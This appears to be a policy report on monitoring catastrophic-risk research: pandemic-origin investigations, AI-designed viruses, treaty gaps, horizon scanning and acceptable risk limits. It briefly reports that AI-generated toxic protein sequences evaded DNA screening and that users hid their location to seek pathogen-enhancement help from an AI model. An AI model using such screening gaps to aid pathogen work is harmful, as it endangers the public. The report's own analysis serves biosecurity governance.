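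Politics also affected the group. The members from China, Russia and Cambodia asked not to be listed as authors, and a fourth member resigned two weeks before publication and withdrew his name. When the report came out, the WHO's director-general said that "all hypotheses must remain on the table" (WHO, 2025). Two months earlier, China had declared its part of the search finished and said investigators should look at laboratories elsewhere. The group's first term ended that October. In Nature's *COVID's origins*, 23 of the original members write that the WHO has proposed a second term and asked for new candidates.

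The WHO estimates that COVID-19 killed at least 20 million people. If an outbreak on that scale did not persuade governments to release their records, a smaller one probably won't. Science|Business reports that the first SARS virus escaped from laboratories in Singapore, Taiwan and Beijing after the 2003 epidemic, and that the Beijing leak infected nine people and killed one. In a survey of 60 biosafety officers, mostly in North America and New Zealand, almost two-thirds said they did not send accident reports outside their institutions.

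#### A body for unexplained outbreaks

NTI first proposed a Joint Assessment Mechanism in 2020 to deal with outbreaks of this kind. It would "establish the facts regarding the origins of an unusual outbreak", so it could start without an accusation. A small permanent unit in the Secretary-General's office would collect health data and less usual evidence, such as satellite images and financial transactions. The Secretary-General could send experts from a standing list when an outbreak looked suspicious.

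If the outbreak turned out to be natural, the WHO would take over again. If it looked like an attack, a state could trigger the existing UN mechanism by making a formal allegation. Accidents most need a settled procedure, but even this proposal leaves the next step after an accident to the Secretary-General's judgement.

NTI thinks the Secretary-General could create the mechanism without a vote in the General Assembly, which would be quick. However, a body created that way could not force a government to admit its experts. The WHO already had a request from its member states to look for the source of COVID-19, but it lacked access to the laboratories. The new mechanism would probably have started sooner, used a wider range of evidence, and spared the WHO some of the quarrel, but it could not have forced access to the files in Wuhan. Getting that access would require governments to agree to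 inspections before an outbreak, when none of them knows whose laboratory will come under suspicion.

### AI-assisted biology

In August 2026 *Science* published a study in which researchers used an AI model to write the genomes of new viruses and then made the viruses. Pappas explains in *Scientists are using AI to design new viruses. What could go wrong?* that they infect only the bacterium *E. coli* and are more than 90% similar to existing viruses. Researchers hope to use such viruses against bacteria that resist antibiotics. The model's training data excluded viruses that infect plants and animals, but that precaution was largely voluntary.

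In September 2026, Anthropic disclosed five cases in which users hid their countries while asking its model Claude to help enhance pathogens or toxins (Kaelber, 2026, *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*). Hiding a location makes it hard to know which government should investigate, though it doesn't prove bad intent.

Many rules touch this work, but none follows it from the computer to the laboratory:

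| Stage | What might apply | Why it may miss the work |
|---|---|---|
| Training a model on genomes | AI laws | The strictest rules are for general-purpose models, and a model that only writes genomes is probably not one |
| Designing a virus | BWC | Peaceful research is lawful, and a design on a computer is hard to find |
| Ordering the DNA | Checks by suppliers | Mostly voluntary, and some suppliers may not check |
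| Making and testing the virus | National laboratory rules | They vary by country and by who pays |
| Someone falls ill | IHR | The virus has already escaped |

Anthropic could notice its five cases because people were using its service. The model behind the *E. coli* viruses is open source, so anyone can run it privately, and other researchers have already adapted it to new tasks. It's also unclear how much protection comes from leaving out training data. Allison Berke of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, told Pappas that nobody knows whether a model could recreate the 1918 pandemic virus from data on other viruses or would need data on influenza.

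Screening DNA orders is the most promising way to intervene, because a design on a computer can't infect anyone until somebody makes it. But suppliers look for resemblances to known threats, and AI can produce sequences that look different. In 2025 Microsoft found that AI-generated sequences for toxic proteins got past the screening software. The researchers quickly supplied patches that reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it. An industry group whose members agree to screen orders estimated a few years ago that it represented about 80% of the world's DNA synthesis capacity, so a determined buyer could try suppliers outside the group.

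#### Can weapons law stretch that far?

Bijl and colleagues argue that the BWC needs no new definition for AI. A pathogen is a biological agent no matter who or what designed it, so making one for hostile purposes is illegal. That is right, but it doesn't cover people who are careless but have no hostile purpose. The International Science Council's *Strengthening compliance and verification under the Biological Weapons Convention* (2025) adds that lists of pathogens and inspections of facilities are becoming less adequate as AI and biotechnology develop.

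Bijl and colleagues would judge laboratories by their conduct because intent is hard to prove. Auditors would score each laboratory from 1 (good) to 4 (alarming) on technical risk, management oversight, negligence and transparency. A laboratory that works on a high-risk agent without suitable containment would score badly even if its staff meant well. A very bad overall score could justify an international investigation.

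The idea is sensible, but the worst score should count for more than the average. The four scores can be averaged, so a laboratory with a 4 for technical risk and a 1 for everything else would average 1.75, close to the second-best tier, which is meant for work that is probably peaceful but a little sloppy. An open, well-managed laboratory with a dangerous virus and poor containment could still start a pandemic. The scheme would also miss someone designing a virus at home.

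The BWC's members are still working out how to get regular scientific advice, a subject that came up at two August meetings UNIDIR (2026) helped hold. Khotcholava (2026), in *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum*, argues that any arrangement they agree on must cover risks from AI. *Breaking (Bad) Biotech* (2026) expresses more doubt that the present treaty suits threats from outside state weapons programmes. Advice would help delegates understand a new design tool, but someone would still need the authority to ask its users what they are making.

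### How much risk does partial coverage leave?

Suppose there are 100 equally dangerous experiments, and a monitoring regime covers 80 of them and removes 90% of the risk from each. The covered experiments then contribute 8% of the original risk and the other 20 contribute 20%, so 28% of the risk remains.

If the rules annoy researchers so much that a quarter of the covered work moves somewhere the regime doesn't apply, 60 experiments are still covered, 40 are not, and 46% of the risk remains.

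| Illustrative case | Risk left inside | Risk left outside | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitoring | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 80% covered, 90% effective | 8% | 20% | 28% |
| Same, after a quarter of the covered work moves out | 6% | 40% | 46% |
| 80% covered, 100% effective | 0% | 20% | 20% |
| 90% covered, 90% effective | 9% | 10% | 19% |

Adding ten experiments to the regime does slightly more good than perfecting it for the 80 it already covers, and is probably easier.

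Even with the losses, the regime in this example cuts the risk by more than half. Work that moves might become more dangerous, for instance because the new laboratory has worse equipment. If a quarter of the covered work moved out, that work would have to become 3.7 times as dangerous before the regime did more harm than good. Real experiments are not equally risky, and if the 20 outside the regime include the worst ones, the 28% figure is far too optimistic.

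#### Does research really move?

The evidence that dangerous research moves to places with laxer rules is weak and mostly anecdotal. After Mexico announced its ban on solar geoengineering experiments, Make Sunsets kept launching balloons in the United States. In 2016 a New York fertility doctor, John Zhang, reported the birth of a baby after a treatment that combined DNA from three people. American rules effectively forbade the treatment, so the embryo transfer took place in Mexico. Neither case involved a catastrophic hazard, and both balloons and embryos are easy to transport.

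A high-containment laboratory is hard to move because it takes years to build and its staff depend on local grants, colleagues and permits. When the United States paused funding for certain influenza research in 2014, Kawaoka's and Fouchier's affected projects were on hold until they got approval to resume in 2019, in the same laboratories. Two projects are limited evidence, but they suggest that researchers sometimes find it easier to wait than to leave.

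Work can also escape the rules without relocating if a private sponsor replaces a public one. In biology, this may be more likely than relocation. AI developers could keep a risky model for internal use instead of releasing it. The 46% figure is a reason to check, when a new rule takes effect, whether the work it restricts has stopped or has only moved or changed funders, but it is not a forecast.

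### The unilateralist's curse

Partial coverage matters even when the people outside the rules are careful and well-meaning, because they can still make mistakes, and one mistake in an irreversible experiment may be enough to cause a catastrophe. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg call this problem the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016).

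Suppose 50 laboratories could each make an organism that nobody should make. Each weighs the benefits and dangers honestly, but has a 1% chance of wrongly deciding to go ahead. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them hold back is 0.99^50, or about 61%, so the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 39%. With 10 laboratories, that chance would be about 10%, and with 200 it would be about 87%.

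Bostrom and colleagues derive this from a simple model. Each person estimates the value of an action with some error, and acts if the estimate is above zero. The estimates are too low as often as they are too high, and everyone wants what is best for the world. The group still acts too often, because the most optimistic member can act however cautious the others are. If the action's true value is −1 and a typical error is also 1, each person has a 16% chance of wrongly acting. With four people, the chance that at least one acts is about 50%.

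They give the example of Thomas Austin, who in 1859 brought a dozen or two European rabbits to Australia for hunting. Many other people could have done so but had not. Austin thought a few rabbits "could do little harm", but their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

Monitoring reduces the problem, but most of the remaining risk soon comes from the laboratories left out. If a regime covered 40 of the 50 laboratories and cut their chance of error from 1% to 0.1% each, the chance that somebody wrongly went ahead would fall from 39% to 13%, and the ten uncovered laboratories would account for most of that 13%.

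#### Is it always a curse?

Bostrom and colleagues recommend that people in this position become less willing to act alone. Such people can share their evidence, or require a larger expected benefit when more people could do the same thing. In one version of the model, where a typical error is 1, each of two people should act only if the benefit looks larger than 0.54, and each of four only if it looks larger than 1.

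The forum post *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* disputes the pessimistic view, and the claim in its title has some merit. Much progress has come from people who ignored their colleagues' objections, and requiring everyone to agree can be just as harmful. Bostrom and colleagues also describe a mirror image of the curse, in which any member of a group can block a good idea. Governments have that power under both the BWC, which requires consensus, and the test ban, which requires ratification by 44 particular states.

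The case for letting people act independently is strong for most research, because others can correct a mistake afterwards, but it is much weaker for research involving a self-spreading organism.

The calculation also assumes that laboratories err independently, which isn't quite true. Scientists read the same journals and apply to the same funders, so their mistakes will overlap, and the real chance that at least one of 50 laboratories makes a mistake is probably below 39%. If they all thought alike, the chance would be only 1%, but if one laboratory was wrong, they all would be. Better sharing of safety findings would help whether or not the errors are independent.

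### Does general law fill the gaps?

Some lawyers think the gaps are smaller than they appear from a list of treaties. Every state has a general duty not to let activities on its territory cause significant harm to other states. This duty comes from customary law, the rules that states follow because they consider them binding, so it applies even to a country that has joined none of the relevant treaties. It requires due diligence, which means taking the precautions a responsible government would take, but not preventing all harm.

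The International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, has made the duty more specific. In 2010, in a dispute over a pulp mill on the river between Argentina and Uruguay, it held that a state must assess a project's environmental effects beforehand if the project may do significant harm across a border. In a July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, which is not binding but carries a lot of weight, the court said that the duty to prevent significant harm also protects the climate system and that states must meet a stringent standard of diligence. A government that allowed a large solar geoengineering trial without assessing it first would now find that hard to defend.

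An AI system could do terrible harm without damaging the environment, so the court's climate opinion is less useful for AI. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) rely instead on the precautionary principle, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no excuse for delaying measures against serious or irreversible harm. They argue that this is a general principle of international law and that, combined with the human right to life, it would oblige governments to regulate AI that might cause human extinction, even though nobody can say how likely that is.

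The argument is attractive because it would require regulation before a disaster, but it depends on two disputed steps. The United States, for example, has long denied that precaution is a binding rule. Human rights treaties also mainly protect people within a state's territory or control, whereas the victims of an AI catastrophe could be anywhere. Even if Druzin and colleagues are right, a duty to regulate doesn't specify which training runs a government should stop.

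#### Before any harm is done

A case between Nicaragua and Costa Rica shows that a state can break general law before any harm is proved, just by failing to assess the effects of a project. In 2010 Costa Rica began to build a road along the San Juan River without assessing the effects on its neighbour. The International Court of Justice ruled in December 2015 that this was unlawful, even though Nicaragua had not proved that the road did significant harm. The ruling came five years after the work began, though, and gave Nicaragua only a declaration that Costa Rica had broken the law. That may be good enough for a road, but it would be useless if the project were to create a mirror bacterium.

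The court can act faster by ordering temporary measures. In 1973 Australia and New Zealand asked it to stop France's atmospheric nuclear tests in the Pacific. The court told France to avoid tests that dropped fallout on the two countries while it considered the case. France denied that the court had jurisdiction and kept testing that summer and the next. The case ended in 1974 after France announced it would stop testing in the atmosphere. The court has since ruled that such orders are binding, but it has no police to enforce them.

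The International Court of Justice can hear a case only if both sides consent. The United States, China and Russia, which carry out much of the research in question, don't accept its general jurisdiction, so another country could usually sue them there only under a treaty that provides for it.

The 2001 draft articles on hazardous activities would require notice to the countries likely to be affected. This is simple for a factory on a shared river, but for a virus that might cause a pandemic, every country would need notice. No office exists to receive such a notice or to study it for smaller countries that have no virologists available.

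General law is most useful to a government that already knows about an experiment and wants grounds to object, but it does little to help anyone find out about one. If a company quietly tried to make a mirror bacterium, its own government might be breaking the law by not supervising the work, but neighbouring countries could not object until they heard about it.

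## Can horizon scanning find hazards that no treaty names?

Horizon scanning can find some hazards before any treaty names them, but two published scans of bioengineering left out mirror life. A scan is a structured search for early signs of new technologies and dangers. Several international bodies run scans or take scientific advice in other ways. Governments are nearly always free to ignore what they are told.

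### How a scan works

A single expert asked to name the next dangerous technology will probably pick something from their own field or from the news. A horizon scan tries to correct for this by asking many people from different fields and having them judge the answers separately before discussing them.

In 2021 the WHO published a scan of dual-use research. CSER, a research centre on existential risk in Cambridge, credits it to Luke Kemp, who also co-wrote the survey of catastrophic risk governance with Catherine Rhodes. Scans of this type have five steps:

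1. The organisers invite experts from different fields and countries, and each of them submits a few issues with a short description.
2. Everyone scores all the issues privately, often from 1 to 1,000. Because nobody sees the other scores, a famous professor cannot sway the rest.
3. The group discusses the issues that did best. Organisers often ask people who didn't propose an issue to check whether it is real and new.
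4. Everyone scores the remaining issues again, still privately.
5. The organisers combine the scores, rank the issues and publish the top of the list.

The second round of scoring lets people change their minds without admitting it to colleagues. In *A transatlantic perspective on 20 emerging issues in biological engineering*, published in 2017, participants cut 70 candidate issues to 20 this way. WHO's *Emerging trends and technologies*, a companion to the dual-use scan, covered public health more broadly and ended with 15 issues.

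#### What the scoring favours

Averaging works well when many people know a little about an issue, but badly when one person knows a lot. Suppose that 20 experts score a list of issues that includes mirror bacteria. One of them has studied mirror bacteria and scores the issue at 950, while the other 19 have barely heard of it and give it 300, so the average is 332.5. In the discussion, the specialist persuades five colleagues to raise their scores to 800, and the average rises to 457.5. An issue that everybody finds moderately interesting and scores at 500 still ranks higher.

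For most purposes this is reasonable, since a lone enthusiast is usually wrong. But organisers looking for catastrophic hazards may need to know what greatly worries a few well-informed people. They could publish a second, short list of issues that a handful of participants scored extremely high, with those participants' reasons.

The 2017 scan looked for issues that were emerging, might have global impact and were little known outside bioengineering. A danger that everyone in the field already talks about, such as a more contagious influenza virus, would score poorly on the last criterion, so a hazard's absence from the final list does not mean that it is small.

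### Who may raise an issue, and who must act?

#### The chemical weapons board

The CWC has the best-established arrangement for horizon scanning. The OPCW's Director-General appoints the 25 members of its Scientific Advisory Board from government nominees, and they serve as individuals rather than as government delegates. The board answers the Director-General's questions and reports on new science that may affect the treaty. He passes its advice to the member states, usually with his own comments.

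Governments don't have to follow the advice, but they sometimes do. In 2002 Russian forces pumped an aerosol of powerful sedatives into a Moscow theatre where terrorists were holding hundreds of hostages, more than 120 of whom died. Some governments argued that the CWC's exception for law enforcement allowed such chemicals. The board advised that when these drugs are sprayed, the margin between a dose that knocks people out and one that kills them is small. In December 2021 the member states voted that spraying them is not legitimate law enforcement.

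That took 19 years, and most of the delay was political. The board is also limited to assessing what somebody is willing to publish or share, as the Novichok case showed.

#### The mechanism under negotiation for the BWC

The BWC has no such board. At the 2022 review conference, its members agreed to develop a mechanism that would review new science and report to them with advice. They also agreed that it should be open to all members, but they have not agreed on how a body that open could produce a useful report.

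A small panel of scientists could write a clear assessment fairly quickly, but most countries would have no seat on it. A group open to all would give every country a voice, but delegates might remove the interesting findings from its reports. Negotiators have mostly worked on combining the two, with an open group for discussion and a smaller committee to draft reports. They have also argued over who would choose the subjects and whether a report would need consensus. If it did, a government could block a finding about a technology its own laboratories were developing.

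Delegates made more progress on this mechanism than on inspections, probably because governments have little to fear from a body that only gives advice. But it is part of the same package as the disputed issue of exports, so it could fail for reasons unrelated to science.

#### The biodiversity convention's search

The Convention on Biological Diversity (CBD) has come closest to a standing scan of one risky field. In 2022 its members set up a process for "broad and regular horizon scanning, monitoring and assessment" of synthetic biology. According to Third World Network, a campaign group critical of the technology, they disagreed that year about how often the scanning should happen. At the next conference, in 2024, one of the two main issues was whether to continue the process.

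Members compromised on another expert group and a plan to help poorer countries build their own expertise. The group met in May 2026, and its report, CBD (2026), notes that it was unclear which applications counted as the latest developments. This matters because a group that cannot define what it is looking for will spend its time on definitions.

The draft decision that diplomats wrote that August contains two opposite options. One would set up a new expert group, with AI as one of its possible subjects, and the other would declare that no group is necessary "at the present time". Square brackets mark two sentences that governments had not agreed on, one recognising the importance of horizon scanning and the other admitting that there is no clear method for spotting new developments.

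They did agree that the secretariat should review all of the convention's work on synthetic biology since 2010, including gaps and overlaps with other organisations. The review is due before the nineteenth conference, which will probably be in 2030. A technology that appears in 2027 could be in wide use by then.

The convention's press release on the Yerevan decisions includes synthetic biology in a list of scientific topics, but the list does not show what happened to the horizon scanning.

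Outsiders have more access here than under the weapons treaties. The draft would invite universities, indigenous peoples, youth organisations and others to send in information. But the convention is about biodiversity, so a hazard that threatened only people would be hard to raise.

#### Across the United Nations

The UN Global Risk Report, first published in 2025, is based on a survey of more than 1,100 people in 136 countries. They rated 28 risks by importance and by how well prepared international institutions are. Comparing the two ratings helps distinguish grave dangers that somebody is working on from those that nobody is. But respondents mostly rate the risks that the survey's designers thought of, and few of them will know anything about, say, mirror ribosomes. The report can therefore show what informed people worry about, but it is unlikely to identify a new hazard.

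The Secretary-General also has a Scientific Advisory Board, which published its brief on mirror life after the scientists' warning of December 2024. The UN's new AI panel summarises research but has no duty to look for hazards that researchers haven't yet described.

| Exercise | Who may raise an issue | Who receives the result |
|---|---|---|
| CWC Scientific Advisory Board | The Director-General and the board's members | The Director-General, then member states |
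| BWC science mechanism (proposed) | Still disputed | Member states |
| CBD process on synthetic biology | Governments and many outside groups | The convention's science body, then all members |
| WHO scan of 2021 | Invited experts | Anyone who reads it |
| UN Global Risk Report | Mainly the UN staff who design the survey | Governments and the public |

None of these arrangements obliges a government to do anything about a hazard, or even to reply.

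### What is on the UN's list of 281 hazards?

The broadest official list of hazards is the Hazard Information Profiles, a standard set of descriptions that governments use to plan for emergencies and record losses consistently. The UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR) and the International Science Council (ISC), a federation of scientific organisations, publish the profiles. UNDRR's *Hazard Information Profiles (HIPs)* (2025) gives the current number as 281, down from 302 in the first edition. According to UNDRR's *Hazard definition and classification review* (2025), 330 authors and reviewers worked on the revision, which sorts the hazards into eight types: hydrological and meteorological, extraterrestrial, geological, environmental, chemical, biological, technological and societal.

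UNDRR and ISC's *Update of the UNDRR-ISC Hazard Information Profiles* (2025), a preliminary version, lists 282 hazards, including snakebites, cyberbullying and diseases of farmed oysters. It omits nearly all the hazards that might come from experiments.

| Hazard | Does it have its own entry? | Nearest entries |
|---|---|---|
| Collider accident | No | None |
| Engineered pathogen | No | Biological agents used as weapons or in similar incidents; known diseases such as smallpox and pandemic influenza |
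| Mirror life | No | Invasive species |
| Geoengineering | No | Volcanic gases and aerosols |
| Advanced AI | No | Seven cyber hazards, including malware and attacks on software suppliers |

#### Why they are missing

The UN's definition of a hazard is not the obstacle, because it expressly includes any "human activity" that may cause death, damage or disruption. But the first edition's authors started from existing glossaries, so they mostly collected hazards that someone had already defined. They then kept a hazard only if it met three criteria:

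- It could affect a community.
- It had measurable components in space and time.
- People could take measures against it both beforehand and afterwards.

A collider disaster arguably fails the second criterion, since nobody has observed one, and certainly fails the third, since nobody could do anything afterwards. Mirror bacteria might also fail the third. The criteria are sensible for an emergency planners' handbook, but they tend to exclude the hazards for which prevention is the only option.

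The editors also classify hazards by their effects. In 2025 they merged several entries on tsunamis that had differed only in whether the cause was an earthquake, a volcano or an underwater landslide. By the same logic, a pandemic that started in a laboratory belongs under the name of the disease. A health ministry can use the current list to plan for that pandemic, but nobody can use it to work out which experiments to watch.

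The choice of hazards also relied heavily on past experience. The chemists who revised their part of the list gave ammonium nitrate its own entry because it had caused so many large explosions, and removed phosphine because accidents with it tend to be small. The entries added in 2025 included space debris, marine heatwaves, tunnel failure and rain. Relying on past experience works well for choosing hazards that occur every year, but poorly for those that have never occurred.

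UNDRR and ISC never meant the list to be a forecast, so it would be unfair to call this a failure. They recommend that future editions look more closely for emerging hazards, and a new numbering system leaves room for additions. An entry for engineered pathogens or loss of control over AI would give governments a shared definition, though it would not regulate anyone. Each profile must also identify the relevant treaties and a coordinating agency, where these exist. If the editors had to leave both fields blank for mirror life, the profile would at least record that it has neither.

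#### Which hazards could escalate?

*Hazards with Escalation Potential*, a 2023 report for UNDRR and the ISC, partly filled the gap. Its authors, who included researchers on existential risk, considered which of the 302 listed hazards could grow into a global or existential catastrophe. In their view, this depends as much on the surrounding conditions as on the hazard itself. For example, an outbreak becomes a catastrophe more easily if hospitals are full, trade stops and governments no longer trust one another.

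This approach includes something that most scans leave out, because they usually cover one technology at a time. It is less useful for the fastest experimental hazards. If mirror bacteria could infect most living things, good hospitals and friendly relations between governments would help, but they probably would not decide the outcome. The approach also started from the official list, so it started with the same omissions.

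### Did past scans find what mattered?

Mirror life is a good test because its danger became widely known in December 2024. Readers can check whether scans published before then mentioned it.

Neither of the two bioengineering scans included mirror organisms in its final list of 20 issues. The second, *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020* (Kemp, Adam and colleagues, 2020), used a larger and more international group of 38 people than the first, from 2017. Someone may have proposed the subject and lost the vote, but readers of the published lists would not have learned of it.

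The 2020 group probably left out mirror cells because they seemed too remote to compete with issues that would matter within five or ten years. Ignorance is a less likely explanation, because *Wired* had published an article by John Bohannon in 2010 on mirror cells and the harm they might do, and the group included Megan Palmer and several other biosecurity specialists.

The 2017 scan listed related work on organisms whose rewritten genetic code prevents ordinary viruses from reproducing in them. Resistance to viruses is also one reason to fear mirror bacteria, so participants had access to part of the argument.

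#### What they caught

In other respects the scans look rather good.

- In 2017 participants warned that lists of named pathogens would become a poor way to manage biological risk. American policy moved away from such lists in 2026.
- They also chose automated tools for designing organisms, which have since become much more powerful.
- In 2020 Kemp and colleagues included the design of proteins by function. Five years later, Microsoft's researchers showed that AI-designed versions of toxic proteins could get past DNA screening.
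- The same list included engineered viruses that attack bacteria. Researchers have now used AI to write the genomes of such viruses.

The scans were less accurate about timing. In 2017, participants put vaccine platforms for new pandemics in their most distant group, more than ten years away, but doctors were giving mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 by the end of 2020. Neither list included the possibility that general-purpose chatbots would be able to advise people on laboratory work.

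The WHO's 2021 scan included a prediction specific enough to check. Research Professional News' *As concerns grow over bioweapons, there is a need for more scrutiny* quotes its warning that heavy funding of coronavirus research might lead, within five years, to better countermeasures but also to "the discovery of more virulent strains". In 2022, scientists at Boston University reported that they had put the spike protein of the mild Omicron variant onto the original COVID-19 virus. The hybrid killed 80% of the mice they infected. It was less deadly to mice than the original virus, which had killed all of them, but far deadlier than Omicron. The university's own committee had approved the work, and people argued publicly over whether federal officials should have reviewed it first. The WHO's warning had been public for about a year, but no one had been required to make a rule in response.

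These examples are too few to yield a success rate, and it is easy to find successes in a list of 20 broad topics. Researchers have done little systematic checking of scans. In 2019 William Sutherland, who took part in both bioengineering scans, and his colleagues reviewed their first scan of threats to nature, ten years after it was done. They found that several of its 15 topics, including microplastic pollution, had become important. But they were assessing their own work, and such a review covers only the topics the scan listed. To measure what the scan missed, someone would also have to list the decade's important developments and count how many it left out.

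#### How the warning about mirror life came about

The specialists who warned about mirror bacteria studied them for a long time and published a technical report of about 300 pages along with their article in *Science*. A horizon scan gives each issue a paragraph or two and perhaps half an hour of discussion. That is enough to notice that something deserves study, but rarely enough to discover that it could be catastrophic. The case against mirror bacteria, for example, required combining immunology, ecology and chemistry.

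Scans would therefore be more useful if they led to investigations. An organiser could set aside money for two or three detailed studies after each round, and reserve one of them for an issue that scored low overall but alarmed a few participants.

### Lists without action

The most common complaint about horizon scans is that they produce little more than long lists. The bioengineering scans listed 40 issues in three years, most of them opportunities or mild concerns. An official who receives such a list has no way to tell which entry might prove as serious a hazard as mirror life, and is not required to find out.

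Some governments and researchers go further and see scanning as a distraction. Outreach Network for Gene Drive Research's *CBD SBSTTA 28 Position Paper on Synthetic Biology* (2026) argues that countries need the capacity to research, develop and benefit from synthetic biology "rather than additional assessments or dedicated horizon-scanning exercises". The network represents developers of gene drives, which spread a chosen gene through a wild population, so it has an interest in fewer assessments. But its point has some force for a country with a handful of biosafety officials, who could do little with another list. Third World Network replies, in effect, that such countries would be the worst off without scans, because they cannot follow a fast-moving field alone. Both groups have a point, and training people to assess new technology would help address both concerns.

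A duty to respond would deal with part of the complaint. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents and makes recommendations, but it cannot issue rules. The Secretary of Transportation must answer each recommendation addressed to the department in writing within 90 days and give reasons for any refusal, so the department can reject a recommendation but cannot ignore it. The CWC's Director-General does something similar when he comments on his board's advice, though member states don't have to answer him.

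If the rule applied to scans, a named official might have to state within six months whether a listed hazard falls under an existing treaty, who will study it further, or why nobody needs to. At the pace of the bioengineering scans, the official would write 13 or 14 replies a year, which a small office could manage. Organisers would also have a reason to keep their lists short and precise, because they would not get clear answers about vague entries.

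It can be hard to identify the official who should respond to a scan's findings. If a scan under the CWC finds a new nerve agent, the OPCW is the obvious recipient of the report. A report on mirror life could go to officials at the WHO, the BWC or the CBD, and each could reply in good faith that it was mainly a matter for one of the others. A report on a collider could go only to the laboratory. A duty to respond therefore works only if someone also has the job of assigning hazards that no existing body clearly covers, and the UN Secretary-General's office is the most likely candidate. Even then, a government could reply politely and do nothing, but other governments would have its reasons in writing and could challenge them.

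## Which experiments should a monitoring regime cover?

An international regime should cover an experiment if scientists can describe how it might start a worldwide disaster that nobody could stop, unless much the same process has already happened many times in nature without harm. The regime could cover an experiment without banning it. For most projects, coverage would only mean that someone outside the laboratory hears of the plan in time to ask questions.

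This rule combines several tests, each of which gives poor results alone. The probability of a disaster is the hardest test to use, although it sounds the most scientific.

### What each test would include

Any regime for monitoring potentially catastrophic experiments has to take into account how bad the worst outcome could be. This criterion excludes most research, where the worst outcome is a fire or a few infections. But severity alone would not give the regime a clear limit, because an inventive person can imagine a catastrophe resulting from almost any experiment. In *Great Uncertainty About Small Things*, the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson (2005) calls an argument that rests only on what an action might lead to a "mere possibility argument". People can make such arguments against almost any action, since almost any action might cause a quarrel that ends in a war.

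A regime could cover fewer experiments by including only those that could cause irreversible harm. Creating a mirror bacterium would qualify, while a small release of sulphur dioxide would not, because the particles fall out of the stratosphere within a year or two. But some permanent harm is limited in size. Johnson (2021), in *Uncertain Risk, Science Experiments, and the Courts*, lists a spacecraft that burns up in the atmosphere and scatters plutonium among the disasters people have feared from science. Nobody could recover the plutonium, but the amount on board would limit the damage.

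Harm that spreads by itself has no such limit. Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, would weigh risks against benefits in the usual way when harm stays local. When harm could spread and cause total ruin, they would forbid the action unless its supporters can show with near-certainty that it is safe. They class small amounts of nuclear energy as a local risk and genetically modified crops as a risk that could spread and cause total ruin, because many people eat the crops and the plants can breed with wild relatives.

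The view that modified crops need international monitoring is disputed, with good reason. Farmers have grown them on a huge scale since the 1990s, and maize, one of the most common, hardly survives unless people sow it. A regime whose only test was whether something can spread would send every new variety of maize to an international committee. It would also miss full-scale solar geoengineering, which could affect the whole world without anything reproducing.

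A natural precedent is useful mainly as a reason to exclude an experiment from monitoring, and only if the precedent was harmless. Cosmic rays, for example, have made collisions like those in a collider for billions of years without destroying the Earth. Smallpox is also natural, but it killed hundreds of millions of people, so its natural occurrence is no reason to exclude experiments with it.

A regime also cannot demand an exact precedent for everything. In *Should We Ban Physics?* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, argued that such a rule would amount to a ban on new physics. Scientists could weigh a rock, but they could not X-ray it without showing that similar X-rays hit rocks all the time. Nor could they run the Large Hadron Collider, because its collisions are not exactly the same as those of cosmic rays.

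A monitoring regime should cover experiments even when outsiders cannot easily check them, though that difficulty should influence how they are monitored. A regime limited to what monitors can detect would cover large colliders, which are impossible to hide, and omit modified viruses, which are far more likely to hurt someone. Some people favor that limit because a rule that nobody can check burdens honest researchers and does not stop the others. But honest researchers need review too. Steinbruner, Harris and colleagues (2007), in *Controlling Dangerous Pathogens*, point out that well-meaning scientists can misjudge their own work, and that most would accept review if their profession treated it as normal. Secret projects would also be easier to notice if everyone else disclosed theirs.

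### How small a risk is small enough?

In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck reported a conversation with Arthur Compton about the atomic bomb project. Compton had apparently decided to call off the first test if the chance of a global catastrophe was greater than three in a million. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, found no calculation that could have produced this figure. He asked Hans Bethe about it through a colleague, and Bethe suggested that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head". But Compton never corrected the story, so he may really have thought that three in a million was about the limit.

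One way to judge such a limit is to calculate the expected number of deaths, which is the probability of a disaster multiplied by the number of people it would kill. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a risk of three in a million amounts to roughly 7,000 expected deaths.

Kent calculated expected deaths by multiplying the published risk limits for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) by a world population of six billion. The CERN physicists had put the risk of a quick disaster over ten years at no more than 2 in 100 million, which means up to 120 expected deaths. The weakest limit in the revised Brookhaven report, 1 in 100,000, means up to 60,000.

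These figures are upper limits, not estimates of how many people RHIC was likely to kill. Kent only asks whether the limits would have been enough without the theoretical case for safety. To answer that, he suggests assuming the risk equals the limit. No government would have approved RHIC if it had been certain to kill 120 people, so the limit alone was not reassuring.

Álvaro de Rújula, one of the CERN physicists, told *New Scientist* that it was "absurd" to multiply the limit by the world's population. He was right that nobody expected 120 people to die, because the collider would kill either no one or everyone. But this hardly supports his objection. Most people would pay extra to avoid a small chance of a huge loss, which is why they buy insurance, and the death of everyone would also prevent all future generations from existing.

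#### Stricter and looser limits

Kent then compared the collider limits with British rules on radioactive waste. Those rules allowed a yearly risk of about one in a million for a natural event that might kill around five people. For an event that would kill six billion people, the same number of expected deaths gives a limit of about 1 in 10<sup>15</sup> per year.

Counting future generations makes the limit stricter still. If ten billion people at a time live for a hundred years each, and humanity lasts for another billion years, a disaster today would prevent about 10<sup>17</sup> lives. That is ten million times the present population in Kent's rounded figures, so the limit falls to 1 in 10<sup>22</sup> per year. Kent admits that this calculation is crude and that people may reasonably reject it.

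Some people at CERN and Brookhaven discussed a much looser standard, the asteroid test. An asteroid ten kilometres wide hits the Earth about once in 100 million years and might wipe out humanity. Under this test, an experiment is acceptable if it adds less than the natural risk, or about one in a billion per year. Kent objects that an industry that killed 10,000 people a year could not excuse itself by pointing out that far more die of natural causes.

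In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), the philosopher Huw Price compares AI with airlines, which have about one serious accident per ten million flights. He suggests this rate as a very rough upper limit on the risk people might accept from AI that threatens the whole species.

The table shows how many expected deaths each limit would allow with eight billion people alive.

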